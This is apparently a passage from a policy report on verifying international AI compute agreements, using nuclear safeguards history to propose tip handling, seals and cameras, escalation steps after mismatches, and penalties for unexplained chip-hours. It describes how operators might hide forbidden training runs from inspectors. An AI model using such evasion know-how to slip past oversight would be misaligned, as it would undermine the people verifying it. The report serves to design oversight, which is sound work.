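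Inspectors also need information from people outside the accounting system. Baker notes that the IAEA receives voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and uses them to choose suspect sites. In 2002 an exiled opposition group publicly identified the secret enrichment plant that Iran was building at Natanz. A campaign group forced the operator of the Tokai fuel plant to act. A secret AI project would need engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom could report it if the agreement gave them a safe way.

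Tips can be wrong, and governments can have reasons to want them believed. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States and Britain claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors in Iraq found no evidence of this, and the claim proved false. A tip should therefore lead to a visit, with any accusation based only on what inspectors find there. A state might also send false tips to get inspectors into a rival's most sensitive laboratory, so the agreement would need a limit on such visits or a penalty for repeated false claims.

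Containment and surveillance cover the time between inspectors' visits. A seal on a storeroom of spare chips shows whether anybody has opened it, and a camera at the loading bay shows whether racks have left. Neither reveals what a working chip computes. In a data centre, they mainly help by keeping the chip account reliable, so that inspectors don't have to recount every chip on each visit.

### Error, malice or neither

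When a check on a declared computing job produces a mismatch, Cankaya wants both sides to follow steps agreed in advance to determine whether the cause was error or malice. Nuclear practice shows why it would be risky to work out those steps only after a mismatch appears. The dispute at the Tokai fuel plant lasted for years, and a discrepancy that European inspectors found at Cadarache in France in 2002 took about two years to settle, according to Lyman.

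The nuclear cases suggest what the steps for a data centre could be:

1. As soon as a test raises an alarm, the operator preserves all logs, model snapshots and recorded traffic for the period, and leaves the chips concerned in place.
2. Within two days, people who do not work for the operator repeat the calculation and test the meters. At THORP, the staff who explained away the first discrepancy belonged to the plant.
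3. Within a week, inspectors rerun more segments of the same jobs and compare the results with independent evidence, such as the power company's meter.
4. If the gap remains, inspectors enter the halls, examine the memory and drives, and interview staff.
5. By a fixed date, a panel chosen in advance publishes its finding.

Besides error and malice, the panel would need a third option for gaps that nobody can explain. Japan traced most of its 206 kg gap by examining waste and calculating decay, but 59 kg remained unexplained. With computing, the evidence needed to explain a gap may never have existed. If the panel had to choose between error and malice anyway, it would be guessing, and could clear a cheat or accuse an honest company.

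An unexplained finding should still have consequences, or every cheat would aim for one. One possibility is to keep a running total of each site's unexplained chip-hours. At the example site, a forbidden run takes 6.9 million chip-hours. Two unexplained gaps of 3.5 million each would exceed that, and the operator would then have to accept closer monitoring, even if nobody had proved what the chips had done. This resembles the nuclear rule that diversion "for purposes unknown" is enough for a finding.

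Governments may be slow to act even on a clear finding. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but did not report it to the UN Security Council until 9 September 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) says that 23 of the board's 35 members voted for the report. The board had repeatedly delayed reporting to give Iran time to change course, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). During those 15 months, 10,000 AI chips could have completed 15 training runs of 10^25 operations each.

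An agreement on AI could leave penalties to a vote but make the early steps automatic, including pausing the chips under investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, idling 10,000 chips for a week would cost an honest operator about $3.4 million, so the agreement would also have to settle who pays if the finding is wrong.
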